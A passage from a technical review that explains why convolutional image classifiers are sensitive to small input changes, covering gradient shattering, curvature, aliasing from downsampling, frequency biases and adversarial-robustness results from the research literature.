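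These rates apply to inputs far enough apart for the coin-flip assumption to hold. If two inputs are so close that they share 99% of their active units in every layer, the same calculation gives a correlation of 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.6, after 50 layers. The assumption also holds on average only with batch normalization. Balduzzi and colleagues found that without it, the share of units active for both inputs rises with depth, so the gradients of a plain network should stay more similar than the first row suggests.

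Their test on convolutional networks used CIFAR-10 photos and untrained networks with 2 to 50 layers, all with batch normalization. In batches of 256 photos, they measured how close the gradients at different photos came to pointing in unrelated directions. As depth increased, the gradients approached this state much faster in networks without skip connections. But different photos are much further apart than a photo and its perturbed copy.

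Shattering is compatible with the theorems in which a single gradient step fools a wide random network. Those theorems only require the gradient to stay stable over a distance of order ‖x‖/√d, where d is the number of values in the input. For an image with many values, this distance is a tiny fraction of the image's length ‖x‖. When the input is a single number, the distance is as large as the input itself, so the gradient can change many times over it without contradicting the theorems.

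All of this is about untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease as a network learns. They also found that shattering makes learning harder. They gave some networks paired ReLU units with mirrored starting weights, so that the kinks cancel and the network is exactly linear before training. On CIFAR-10, such networks with up to 198 layers performed comparably to residual networks, even without skip connections. Ordinary networks without skip connections got steadily worse with depth.

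### Grainy and shifting gradient maps

Researchers often display the gradient of a trained network's output as an image to see which pixels the output responds to. These maps tend to look grainy. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) traces the graininess to sharp changes in the function the network computes.

The argument involves two spectra. The first describes the gradient map as a sum of waves across the image, and fine grain appears as a heavy tail at high spatial frequencies. The second describes the network's output as a sum of waves in the pixel values. A smooth function has little high-frequency content, but a kink contains waves of every frequency, which gives this spectrum a heavy tail too. A theorem relates the two tails for data such as photos, in which neighboring pixels have similar values.

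Nobody can compute the second spectrum for a real network, so they tested the idea by changing the activation function. They used softplus,

(1/β) ln(1 + e^(βx)),

where β now sets the sharpness of the bend. As β increases, softplus approaches ReLU. They trained otherwise identical convolutional networks on four sets of images and measured the average spatial frequency of the gradient maps. It rose with β on all four. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it was 0.390 for ReLU and 0.202 for softplus with β = 0.9, in the paper's units.

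This is good evidence that ReLU's kinks make gradient maps grainier, but weaker evidence that the gradient changes quickly between nearby inputs. A linear classifier with noise-like weights has a very grainy gradient map, but the map is the same for every image. The theorem's assumptions exclude such cases, and its proof relies on a linear approximation around a single sharp change and on the theory of very wide networks. Mehrpanah and colleagues also found that depth had little effect on the spectra of their trained networks, whereas depth shatters the gradients of random networks.

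Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* that noise in the input should move the features of a convolutional network's gradient map sideways, because max pooling sends the gradient only to the largest value in each window. If two neighboring values in a window are 0.50 and 0.48, noise that raises the second by 0.03 moves the whole gradient one position over, while the pooled output rises by only 0.01. Noise can also switch on inactive ReLU units, which lets the gradient pass through them.

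In one experiment, researchers used a weather model that combines convolution with attention. They computed the gradient of predicted rainfall around Paris with respect to high-altitude wind, then added noise to the wind field. At noise levels that increased the forecast error by less than 1%, the center of the gradient map moved an average of 10 to 15 kilometers, or about 4 to 6 grid points. When the model ran on its own output to forecast five hours ahead, the shift reached about 115 kilometers.

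This matches the definition of a rough function, because the gradient changes while the output hardly does. However, the noise affected only one of the model's 21 input channels, which may partly explain why the forecast changed so little. The noise was also very strong, with a standard deviation at the standard setting of a fifth of the wind field's range, equivalent to 51 gray levels in a photo. Because the model contains attention layers, we can't tell from this experiment how much of the shift comes from convolution or pooling.

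### Curvature before and after robust training

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, measured roughness at a scale closer to that of an attack. They studied the loss of a ResNet-18 as a function of the input image. A function's curvature is the rate at which its gradient changes, and the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, gives it in every direction.

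The class scores of a ReLU network have zero curvature inside each linear region, so exact second derivatives can't be used to measure how quickly the gradient changes between nearby inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead computed the gradient at two points a finite distance apart and divided the difference by the distance. This captures the combined effect of all the kinks between the two points.

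On CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the network's loss curved strongly in a few directions and hardly at all in most others. After a few more epochs of training on adversarial examples, the curvature dropped sharply.

Curvature can make an attack shorter. Suppose the loss has to rise by c to change the label, its gradient has length g, and the gradient grows at a rate of ν along the attacker's path. The required distance r then satisfies

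g·r + ½ν·r² = c.

With c = 1 and g = 1, an attack must move the input a distance of at least 1 if the loss is linear, ½ if ν is 4, and ⅓ if ν is 12. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues prove that if the loss is quadratic and ν is its largest curvature, no successful perturbation can be shorter than this. The limit is exact when the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. In their networks, the cosine of the angle between the gradient and that direction averaged 0.43 before the extra training and 0.90 after it, compared with about 0.02 for random directions.

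To test whether low curvature causes robustness, researchers trained networks without adversarial examples and instead penalized changes in the gradient along a high-curvature direction. The table shows ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10. The attack takes 20 gradient steps and can change each pixel value by up to 8 gray levels.

| Training | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% |
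| Curvature penalty | 81.2% | 36.3% |
| Adversarial examples from the start | 79.4% | 43.7% |

A penalty on curvature can make gradient-based attacks fail without making the network any safer, so the researchers also tried other attacks on a larger network. Increasing the number of attack steps from 20 to 100 lowered the network's accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%, and an attack that doesn't use gradients left it at 44.5%. These results suggest that most of the gain in robustness is real.

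The result can be reconciled with the claim by Goodfellow and colleagues that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear. Linearity explains why many small changes add up, while curvature lets an attacker gain even more than the initial gradient predicts. Removing the curvature removes that extra gain, but a linear function can still be steep enough to be vulnerable.

Gradient stability is also a poor measure of robustness. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) attacked small convolutional networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and compared the direction of the gradient from one attack step to the next. Networks trained on adversarial perturbations of different sizes had similar gradient stability but substantially different accuracy under attack.

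### The distance an attack needs

Whether a function is nearly linear depends on the distance considered. Adding x to the rough function from the beginning gives x + 0.01 sin(500x). Its gradient swings between −4 and 6 within a distance of 0.006, so the function can fall over a tiny step even though it rises overall. But over a distance of 1, it stays within 0.01 of a straight line. A single gradient step works if its gradient reflects the trend over the distance to the class boundary.

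Comparing attacks with different numbers of steps therefore gives a rough test of how quickly a trained network's gradient changes between nearby inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues let attacks change each pixel value by at most 4 gray levels and measured the share of CIFAR-10 images that ResNet-18 still classified correctly.

| Attack | Before extra training | After training on adversarial examples |
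|---|---|---|
| 1 gradient step | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| 7 gradient steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| 20 gradient steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

Before the extra training, updating the gradient between steps made a big difference, so the gradient must have changed substantially within 4 gray levels. But a single step still caused errors on more than half of the images. If the gradient had been like white noise at this scale, a step in its initial direction would have done little more than a random perturbation. After the extra training, one step worked almost as well as 20, as expected if the loss is close to linear over that distance.

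In ImageNet networks, the gradient seems to change over even shorter distances. Szymkowiak and colleagues found that the Jacobian's predictions already failed for input changes of about one gray level. Yet a first DeepFool step roughly a tenth that size changed the label of some images.

In ordinary trained networks, the gradient thus changes substantially over a distance comparable to the one an attack needs. For some images, the boundary is close enough for a linear prediction to work, while for others an attacker has to recompute the gradient a few times. Both can happen even when gradients at nearby points are related.

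### The fractal-code hypothesis

Features would be even rougher if they formed a fractal, with new detail at every magnification and no well-defined gradient. This idea comes from neuroscience. In *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019) recorded about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice while the mice viewed thousands of images.

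They calculated the covariance matrix of the responses, which describes how the neurons' activities vary together across images. Its eigenvalues are the variances along the principal components, the independent directions in which the responses vary. For natural images, the nth largest variance was roughly proportional to 1/n.

They also proved that if the responses depend smoothly on an input with d dimensions, then in the limit of infinitely many neurons the variances must fall faster than

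n^(−α), with α = 1 + 2/d.

The threshold is 3 for a one-dimensional input and close to 1 for natural images, which vary in many dimensions. The mouse responses were therefore about as high-dimensional as smooth responses can be.

A model from Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025), in *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, makes it easy to see where the threshold comes from. The input is an angle θ, and the features come in N pairs,

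n^(−α/2) cos(nθ) and n^(−α/2) sin(nθ), for n = 1, 2, …, N.

The variance of each feature in the nth pair is proportional to n^(−α). Differentiating with respect to θ multiplies the size of each feature by n, so the squared length of the gradient is

1^(2−α) + 2^(2−α) + … + N^(2−α).

If α is 4, this sum stays below 1.65 for any number of pairs. If α is 2, every term is 1 and the sum is N, so the gradient grows without limit as N increases. The sum converges only if α is greater than 3, which is the threshold for d = 1. The gradient is still finite for any fixed number of features. For example, its length is about 32 when α is 2 and there are 1,000 pairs.

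The hypothesis for artificial networks is that they are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations because their variances fall too slowly. The theorem doesn't imply that fast decay makes a network robust, since multiplying every feature by 1,000 makes the network 1,000 times as steep without changing the decay exponent.

### Testing the hypothesis on artificial networks

Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020), in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, trained networks on MNIST digits with a penalty that pushed the nth variance towards 1/n, from the tenth onward. In a network with one hidden layer of 2,000 units, this clearly improved robustness to both one-step and 40-step gradient attacks, without training on adversarial examples. The penalty worked by spreading the variance over more dimensions than in the ordinary network. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that networks are fragile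 because their variances decay too slowly.

In a deeper fully connected network, with three hidden layers, imposing the 1/n pattern on all three helped, but imposing it on only the last did not. In a small convolutional network, imposing it on only the last hidden layer worked about as well as imposing it on every layer.

In another test on the fully connected network, Nassar and colleagues made the second hidden layer's variance equal in every direction, the worst case under the theory. The network became more fragile, and restoring a 1/n tail in the next layer didn't reverse this. This suggests that too much roughness can do harm and that the last layer's spectrum may not show it. A penalty on the gradient of the loss protected better against attacks than the 1/n penalty did, yet the resulting networks didn't follow 1/n, so a network can be robust without that pattern.

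In *Towards Unifying Smooth Neural Codes with Adversarially Robust Representations*, Schaeffer, Casademunt and Mudur tested the hypothesis on eleven widely used convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, including versions of AlexNet, VGG and ResNet. They ran 3,000 ImageNet photos through the networks and computed the variances of the features just before the class scores. The variances fell faster than 1/n in all eleven, so by this criterion none of the networks is fractal, although all of them belong to families that are vulnerable to attack.

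They also looked at ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, some with adversarial examples and one without. The exponent was around 4 in all of them, even though adversarial training makes networks much more robust.

This is a student report from a university course, and it is inconsistent about which side of the threshold counts as fractal. The researchers also distrust their own test of a Jacobian penalty because they could only penalize a rough substitute for the Jacobian's size. The measurement on the eleven ImageNet networks deserves more confidence than the rest because it is simpler and uses publicly available weights. But it covers only one layer of each network, and experiments by Nassar and colleagues show why earlier layers could matter.

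Even a fractal code could be useful. Tatsukawa and Teramae calculated how accurately an ideal decoder could recover the angle θ from their model's features when both the input and the features are noisy. The accuracy rises to its maximum as α falls towards 3, and stays there below 3. The low-frequency features remain intact, so a decoder can rely on them and ignore the erratic ones. This result is about random noise, and a classifier that uses the erratic features could still be vulnerable to a deliberate perturbation.

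Neuroscientists also disagree about how closely the mouse data follow 1/n, though the mathematical threshold doesn't depend on the answer. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025) finds that the later variances fall faster than Stringer and colleagues reported, which makes the responses lower-dimensional. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* reanalyzes the same recordings with another method and estimates a dimension of about 150, which supports the original finding that the responses are high-dimensional.

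### Apparent fractals in finite networks

A result from Schaeffer and colleagues shows how the criterion can mislead. They trained a small ReLU network on CIFAR-10, then gave it versions of the photos that varied in only a few dimensions. The table compares the network's exponents with the threshold and with the exponents for mice shown similarly simplified images.

| Input dimensions | Threshold | Mouse cortex | Small CIFAR-10 network |
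|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.25 | 1.49 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.65 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 3 | 3.51 | 1.20 |

The network's features can't be fractal, even though its exponents are all below the threshold of 3 and make them look that way. A network made of convolutions, ReLU, max pooling and fully connected layers is piecewise linear, with a finite number of regions and a largest possible gradient. If its input moves around a smooth closed loop, each feature traces a curve with finitely many kinks. The amplitudes of the waves that make up this curve eventually shrink at least as fast as 1/n², so their variances shrink at least as fast as 1/n⁴. That gives an exponent of at least 4, which is well above the threshold.

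The theorem concerns the limit of infinitely many features, but Schaeffer and colleagues fitted their exponents to the tenth through 316th variances. A low exponent in that range can show that the features are rough at the scales those components describe, but not that the roughness continues at finer scales.

The ten-layer tent network has the same limitation. Its graph looks equally jagged at every magnification up to about 1,000, as a fractal's would. At higher magnifications, the graph is visibly made of straight lines, 1,024 in total. Adding another layer halves the length of these pieces, but they remain straight at any finite depth.

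## What striding, pooling and small filters contribute

Every deep ReLU network has kinks and products of many layers, but convolutional design adds two further possible causes of sensitivity. Most convolutional networks shrink their feature maps by striding or pooling, and they apply the same small filters at every position.

### How downsampling breaks shift invariance

A convolutional layer with a stride of 1 applies the same filters at every position, so if the image moves one pixel to the left, the feature map moves one position to the left and otherwise stays the same, except at the edges. Averaging each map into a single number, as a ResNet does at the end, should then give the same result wherever the object is.

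Downsampling, which keeps only some of the positions, breaks this rule. For example, max pooling the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 in pairs gives 0, 1, 0, 1. With its ends joined, the row shifted one step to the left becomes 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, which pools to 1, 1, 1, 1. The shift raises the average of the pooled values from 0.5 to 1.

*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) uses this example to separate max pooling into two steps. The first step takes the larger of two neighbors at every position, which gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. This output moves with the image, so the first step is harmless. The second step keeps every other value, which gives either 0, 1, 0, 1 or 1, 1, 1, 1, depending on where it starts.

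This distortion is aliasing, which occurs when a signal is sampled too coarsely for its finest detail. The sampling theorem requires more than two samples per cycle of the finest wave. The row 1, −1, 1, −1 completes a cycle every two positions. Keeping every other value leaves 1, 1, or −1, −1 if the row is first shifted by one position, so a fine pattern that averaged zero becomes uniform brightness.

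Aliasing doesn't amplify the change in this example. The shift changes four of the eight inputs by 1, so the input change has a Euclidean length of 2. Two of the four pooled values change by 1, so the output change has a length of about 1.4. A one-pixel shift of a photo is hard to see, but it can change the values beside a sharp edge by more than 100 gray levels. A network's sensitivity to such shifts may therefore have a different cause from its sensitivity to adversarial perturbations of one or two gray levels.

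### One-pixel shifts in trained networks

In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) tested six trained networks on 1,000 ImageNet photos. In one test, they cut a random square out of each photo and moved the square diagonally by one pixel. In another, they shrank the photo to about 100 pixels, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel. The table shows how often the predicted label changed for five of the networks, which came from two software libraries.

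| Network | Moved crop | Moved small photo on black |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (PyTorch) | 6.2% | 18% |
| VGG16 (Keras) | 5% | 11% |
| ResNet-50 (PyTorch) | 6.1% | 20% |
| ResNet-50 (Keras) | 14% | 29% |
| DenseNet121 (PyTorch) | 6.8% | 19% |

Of two further tests, one filled the background with colors blended from the photo, and the other enlarged the small photo by one pixel instead of moving it. Nobody searched for the most harmful shift in these tests, so the rates describe ordinary changes rather than attacks.

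The sensitivity grew with depth. Azulay and Weiss trained separate classifiers on the features of intermediate layers and found that a one-pixel shift changed fewer than 5% of the labels predicted from early layers, but a growing share of those predicted from deeper ones. Each round of downsampling makes exact invariance rarer. After five layers with a stride of 2, only shifts by multiples of 32 pixels are guaranteed to change nothing about the features except their position. Azulay and Weiss report a combined stride of 60 for InceptionResNetV2, so the guarantee covers one in 3,600 two-dimensional shifts.

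Sensitivity caused by aliasing is regular in that it repeats with the stride. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) reports that the accuracy of VGG-based models peaks whenever the shift matches the pooling stride and dips in between. Zhang's layer-by-layer measurements on a VGG network also show a repeating pattern, with a period that doubles at each downsampling step. Zhang also plotted the probability of the correct class against the size of the shift, though, and described that jagged curve as "chaotic".

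### Why shifted training images don't cure it

Training on randomly placed crops could have taught the networks to ignore one-pixel shifts. Azulay and Weiss argue that it did so only for images similar to the training images, which are far from a random sample of possible views. In ImageNet's photos of Tibetan terriers, for example, the dog's face is usually in the center and about the same size.

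To test this, they used ResNet-50 features to measure how closely each test photo resembled its ten most similar training photos. Moving the crop by one pixel almost never changed the label of the most typical photos, but it changed the label of the least typical ones almost 30% of the time.

Another possible explanation is that networks are less certain about unusual photos, so any small change is more likely to change the decision. Azulay and Weiss found that one network's confidence predicted how stable the others were, but less well than resemblance to the training photos did. Low confidence may therefore explain some of the instability.

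Training ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 with extra images that had been shrunk and moved made their predictions more stable, mainly for images of the sizes used in training. At other sizes, the networks remained sensitive.

### Blurring before sampling

The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur a signal before sampling it. Zhang added a blur just before the sampling step in both max pooling and strided convolutions. In the example above, a blur with weights ¼, ½, ¼ turns 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 into 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75. Keeping every other value gives either 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 or 0.75 four times. These two results are much closer to each other than those without the blur, and both average 0.75.

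Zhang retrained several ImageNet networks with this change. In the table, the blur is five positions wide, and consistency is how often a network gives the same label to two randomly shifted versions of a photo.

| Network | Consistency, original | Consistency, blurred | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.2% | 82.5% | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| VGG16 | 88.5% | 90.2% | 71.6% | 72.3% |
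| ResNet-18 | 85.1% | 88.3% | 69.7% | 71.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 89.2% | 91.3% | 76.2% | 77.0% |

The gains in accuracy were surprising because blurring discards information. Consistency improved modestly, and ResNet-50 still classified the two images differently in 8.7% of pairs, down from 10.8%. The improvement was much larger on CIFAR-10 for a VGG network trained without shifted images, where a blur seven positions wide raised consistency from 88.1% to 98.1%. With shifted training images, consistency rose from 96.6% to 98.8%.

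Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's ImageNet networks on small photos with a black background and found that a one-pixel shift still changed about 15% of labels. They blame the activation functions, which can create new fine detail after the blur. Suppose a feature map contains a single 1, and a blur with weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 spreads it out. Sampling every other position gives 0, 4, 4, 0 or 1, 6, 1, 0, depending on where the 1 was. Both add up to 8, so the shift doesn't change the total. But if the next layer subtracts 5 and applies ReLU, the first row becomes all zeros and the second becomes 0, 1, 0, 0.

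Removing all downsampling solves the problem of sensitivity to shifts. Azulay and Weiss trained two small AlexNet-style networks on CIFAR-10, one with downsampling and one without. Both were about 80% accurate, but the one without downsampling was perfectly invariant to shifts, even when tested on small images on a black background, at a size it had never seen. This is strong evidence that downsampling causes the sensitivity. However, running every layer at full resolution takes a great deal of computation for large photos.

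Blurring also made ResNet-50 somewhat more stable under random noise. In short clips where each frame adds slightly different noise to a photo, the predicted label changed between consecutive frames 14.0% of the time in the original network and 12.4% of the time in the blurred one. Zhang left for future work the question of whether blurring protects against small adversarial perturbations.

### Shift sensitivity in newer models

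In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) repeated the one-pixel test on newer models. Their shifts imitate a slight turn of a camera, so one column of pixels leaves the picture on one side and a new one enters on the other. They recorded how often the shift changed the predicted label and how often it changed which of about 1,300 other photos of the same class had the most similar features. In the table, a worst shift is the most harmful one-pixel shift for that photo.

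| Model | Most similar photo changes, random shift | Most similar photo changes, worst shift | Label changes, worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 24.0% | 53.7% | 13.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 13.7% | 34.4% | 5.7% |
| OpenCLIP | 18.0% | 43.0% | 14.6% |
| DINOv2 | 15.2% | 37.6% | 6.6% |
| AFC | 3.5% | 10.2% | 2.7% |

OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, was still sensitive after training on two billion captioned images. The similar-photo test is strict, though, because a tiny change in the features can swap the order of two photos that are almost equally similar to the test image. These percentages therefore don't show how far the features moved.

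AFC is a convolutional network designed to avoid aliasing, including the aliasing caused by activation functions. Its output doesn't change when an image is shifted and the pixels that leave one side reappear on the other, so its changes in the table must come from the new pixels at the border. These changes are far less frequent than those in the ordinary networks. This suggests that aliasing causes much of the ordinary networks' sensitivity, although AFC also differs from them in other ways.

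Shifman and Weiss also found a remedy that requires no retraining. A fixed formula scores every 140×140 crop of the photo, and the model receives only the crop with the highest score. After a small shift, the same crop usually still scores highest, so the model receives exactly the same pixels. With DINOv2, the share of photos whose most similar photo stayed the same after every one-pixel shift rose from 62% to 95%, while accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.4%.

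Vision transformers also downsample, because they turn each image patch into a single token. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, redesigned the XCiT transformer to remove aliasing. They tested it with shifts that wrap pixels around the image, which avoids border effects. Consistency rose from 91.4% to 99.5% in the small version and from 83.7% to 99.2% in an even smaller one. Accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 percentage points.

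They compared this with adaptive sampling, Chaman and Dokmanic's earlier remedy. Adaptive sampling keeps whichever set of positions has the most energy, as *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (2026) explains. In the max-pooling example, it would choose 1, 1, 1, 1 over 0, 1, 0, 1 whether or not the row had moved. Adaptive sampling made the smaller XCiT perfectly consistent for whole-pixel shifts, but only 87.5% consistent for half-pixel shifts, compared with 98.7% for the alias-free design.

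### Pooling that networks learn

A filter whose weights are all equal computes an average, so a network can learn to pool even in layers that have no pooling built in. Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2023) found that networks do learn to pool this way, in *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training*. In a VGG network trained on ImageNet, the filters of every layer except the first became smoother during training. On CIFAR-10, the filters of layers 2 to 6 became smoother.

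Researchers compared smooth random deformations, which move each pixel slightly, with random noise of the same Euclidean length. They measured sensitivity as the squared distance an image's features moved, divided by the average squared distance between the features of two different images. In trained networks, deeper layers were less sensitive to deformations but more sensitive to noise. Among networks trained on CIFAR-10, those with lower test error were typically more sensitive to noise.

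One experiment tested whether spatial pooling was responsible by shuffling the connections between channels while leaving the individual filters intact. This destroys any pooling across channels but preserves pooling across positions. Sensitivity to deformations, relative to noise, still fell from layer to layer, but less than before the shuffling, so the networks used both kinds of pooling.

Averaging makes a network more sensitive to noise because ReLU, applied first, keeps the noise from cancelling out as it usually would in an average. Suppose we add noise with a standard deviation of 1 to 100 positions whose values are all zero. The average of the 100 values is typically about 0.1 away from zero. If ReLU first sets the negative values to zero, the average is about 0.4. Averaging over more positions brings the first average closer to zero but leaves the second at about 0.4.

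Tomasini and colleagues confirmed this in networks trained to decide whether two bright pixels were closer together than a set distance. The exact positions of the pixels didn't matter, and the networks learned almost uniform filters. Sensitivity to noise grew in proportion to the area over which the layers had pooled. In networks with tanh, which doesn't remove negative values, sensitivity stayed roughly constant.

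This appears to conflict with Zhang's finding that blurring makes labels more stable under noise. However, Tomasini and colleagues measured how far the features move, and features can move a long way without changing the label. Their analysis also covers only typical noise, not worst-case perturbations.

### Why a narrow filter is broad in frequency

A filter only three pixels wide can't respond to one spatial frequency and ignore all the others. For example, a filter that averages three neighboring pixels leaves uniform brightness unchanged, but it only reduces other patterns. A wave that repeats every four pixels shrinks to a third of its height, and so does the finest pattern, which alternates from pixel to pixel. A filter has to average the entire row to respond to uniform brightness and nothing else. By the uncertainty principle of Fourier analysis, the narrower a filter is in space,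 the more widely its response must spread over frequencies.

Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, propose that this makes convolutional networks rely on fine detail, which attackers can exploit. Their argument also depends on which solutions training favors, because the uncertainty principle equally prevents a narrow filter from responding only to fine detail.

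This work builds on a theorem by Gunasekar and colleagues about linear networks, which have no activation functions. If the layers are fully connected, training favors solutions with a small sum of squared overall weights. If the network has L layers with shared filters as wide as the image, training favors solutions with a small sum over frequencies, where each term is the magnitude of the overall weight on that frequency raised to the power 2/L.

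Suppose two waves are equally useful for telling classes apart, and the weights on them must add up to 8. In the fully connected network, weights of 4 and 4 give a sum of 32, while 8 and 0 give 64, so training spreads the weight over both waves. In a three-layer convolutional network, 4 and 4 give about 5, while 8 and 0 give 4, so training concentrates the weight on a single wave. The theorem doesn't determine whether that wave will be coarse or fine, but Ortega Caro and colleagues argue that narrow filters make a fine one more likely.

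### The planted-cue experiment

To test this, Ortega Caro and colleagues added an artificial cue to CIFAR-10 photos. They generated one random pattern for each class, restricted it to a band of low, medium or high spatial frequencies, and added it to every training and test photo of that class. A network that learned to use the cue could classify the photos almost perfectly without recognizing anything in them. The table gives the test accuracy of linear networks with three hidden layers. Without a cue, these networks scored roughly 35% to 41%.

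| Network | Low-frequency cue | Medium-frequency cue | High-frequency cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small shared filters | 100% | 94.17% | 98.47% |
| Small filters, different at each position | 100% | 47.36% | 54.73% |
| Shared filters as wide as the image | 100% | 39.80% | 40.97% |
| Fully connected | 100% | 46.37% | 41.21% |

The high-frequency cue was a thousand times weaker than the low-frequency one, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. In the last column, sharing wide filters had little effect, and making unshared filters small had a moderate effect. Accuracy came close to 100% only when the filters were both small and shared. Depth also mattered, since a network with small shared filters but a single hidden layer scored 53.60%.

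A linear fully connected network of this size can compute anything that the linear convolutional one can, so it could have used the cue too. The difference must come from the solutions that training tends to produce.

Another version of the experiment included ReLU networks and used a cue made up of about a fifth of all frequencies, scattered across the whole range. Networks with small shared filters scored 98.8%, those with full-width filters 79.5% and fully connected ones 59.6%. This shows that ReLU networks with shared filters also learn such cues easily, but the experiment doesn't test for a preference for fine detail because the cue wasn't limited to high frequencies.

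### Limits of the high-frequency bias

Attacks on CIFAR-10 networks with small shared filters also contained more fine detail than attacks on the other types of network, even without a planted cue. Attacks on MNIST networks showed no such difference. Ortega Caro and colleagues attribute this to the digits, which contain little useful fine detail, so the bias depends on the data as well as the architecture.

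The journal version of the study, *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* (Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2024), covers five image datasets. SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 fit the hypothesis, while MNIST and Fashion-MNIST behave differently. The researchers also varied the filter width from 3 to 32 pixels, the full width of the image. Wider filters had a smaller share of high frequencies in their learned weights.

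These results don't necessarily conflict with the smooth filters that Tomasini and colleagues found, because the two groups measured different things. Tomasini and colleagues looked at individual layers, and the first layer was an exception to the trend, while Caro and colleagues looked at how the whole network responds to its input.

In the earlier version, Ortega Caro and colleagues also attacked vision transformers, which mostly lack convolutions. For comparison, they used a ResNet-18 whose training they stopped early, so that all the models were about 80% accurate on CIFAR-10. The perturbations for the transformers had more of their energy in low frequencies than those for the ResNet. A transformer's first layer is a convolution with a large stride, because it applies the same weights to every patch. Giving each patch its own weights shifted the perturbations towards even lower frequencies.

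The attacks still succeeded on 99.7% to 100% of images for every architecture, convolutional or not. Small shared filters therefore affect what a successful perturbation looks like, but networks without them are also vulnerable. Because nearly every attack succeeded, the test can't show whether some networks would have resisted weaker attacks better than others.

### Single waves that fool many networks

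Tsuzuku and Sato (2018) point out in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* that convolutions preserve a wave's frequency, so the input direction that a stack of linear convolutions stretches most can always be chosen to be a single wave, with some mixture of colors. This remains true with residual connections and normalization. Downsampling makes some waves indistinguishable, so the most sensitive direction becomes a combination of waves, though only a few.

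Real networks aren't linear, so Tsuzuku and Sato tested whether single waves also disturb them. They chose one wave by trial and error and added it to every photo. The attack requires only the predicted labels, not gradients. The table shows how often the same wave changed the labels predicted by four ImageNet networks, compared with random noise under the same limit on how much each pixel value could change.

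| Network | Noise, up to 10 gray levels | Wave, up to 10 gray levels | Noise, up to 20 gray levels | Wave, up to 20 gray levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 8.2% | 34.6% | 14.9% | 62.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 8.5% | 38.7% | 16.1% | 68.5% |
| VGG16 | 11.5% | 49.7% | 19.7% | 76.3% |
| DenseNet | 9.5% | 36.8% | 16.7% | 63.5% |

The wave was more effective at 10 gray levels than noise was at 20, so the size of the change doesn't explain the gap between them. But 10 gray levels is several times more than an attack designed for a particular image requires, and the wave is visible as a regular texture. On CIFAR-10, where Tsuzuku and Sato chose a separate wave for each network, the waves changed 51% to 82% of labels at 10 gray levels. On MNIST, the waves had almost no effect on three of the four networks, and the fourth was also very sensitive to random noise.

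These findings help explain why perturbations transfer between networks. To the extent that they behave linearly, two convolutional networks with unrelated weights both have waves as their natural directions. The weights determine which waves have the largest effect, but small filters limit how much the response can differ between similar frequencies. One wave can therefore disturb both networks as long as they are sensitive to roughly the same band of frequencies. The fully connected networks that Tsuzuku and Sato tested mostly had no such sensitive bands, which suggests that the convolutional architecture is partly responsible for transfer. Architecture can't be the whole explanation, because Szegedy and colleagues also observed transfer between networks without convolutions.

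The ImageNet networks were most sensitive to waves of low and middle frequency and fairly robust to high-frequency ones, so not every convolutional network is most vulnerable to changes in fine detail. This doesn't contradict the planted-cue experiment, which compares architectures on small images.

### Frequencies that carry an attack

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, attacked a network by changing each pixel value by up to 8 gray levels. They then removed all frequencies above a limit from the altered images and measured the network's accuracy on the filtered images, raising the limit step by step.

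For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the attacked images at first rose with the frequency limit, almost exactly as it did for unaltered images, so the low frequencies of the perturbation did little harm. Accuracy peaked at around 40%, then fell to 0% as the middle and high frequencies were added back. For transformers, even the low and middle frequencies did damage. The pattern was similar on two other image datasets and with four kinds of attack.

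Chen and colleagues suggest that filtering out the harmful frequencies can make convolutional networks less vulnerable. But the filter also removes detail that the network needs, which lowers accuracy, as the peak of 40% shows. The attacks were also designed for unfiltered images. An attacker who knew about the filter could look for a perturbation among the frequencies it lets through, and the results for transformers show that low and middle frequencies can be enough to fool a network.

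## What training and data add

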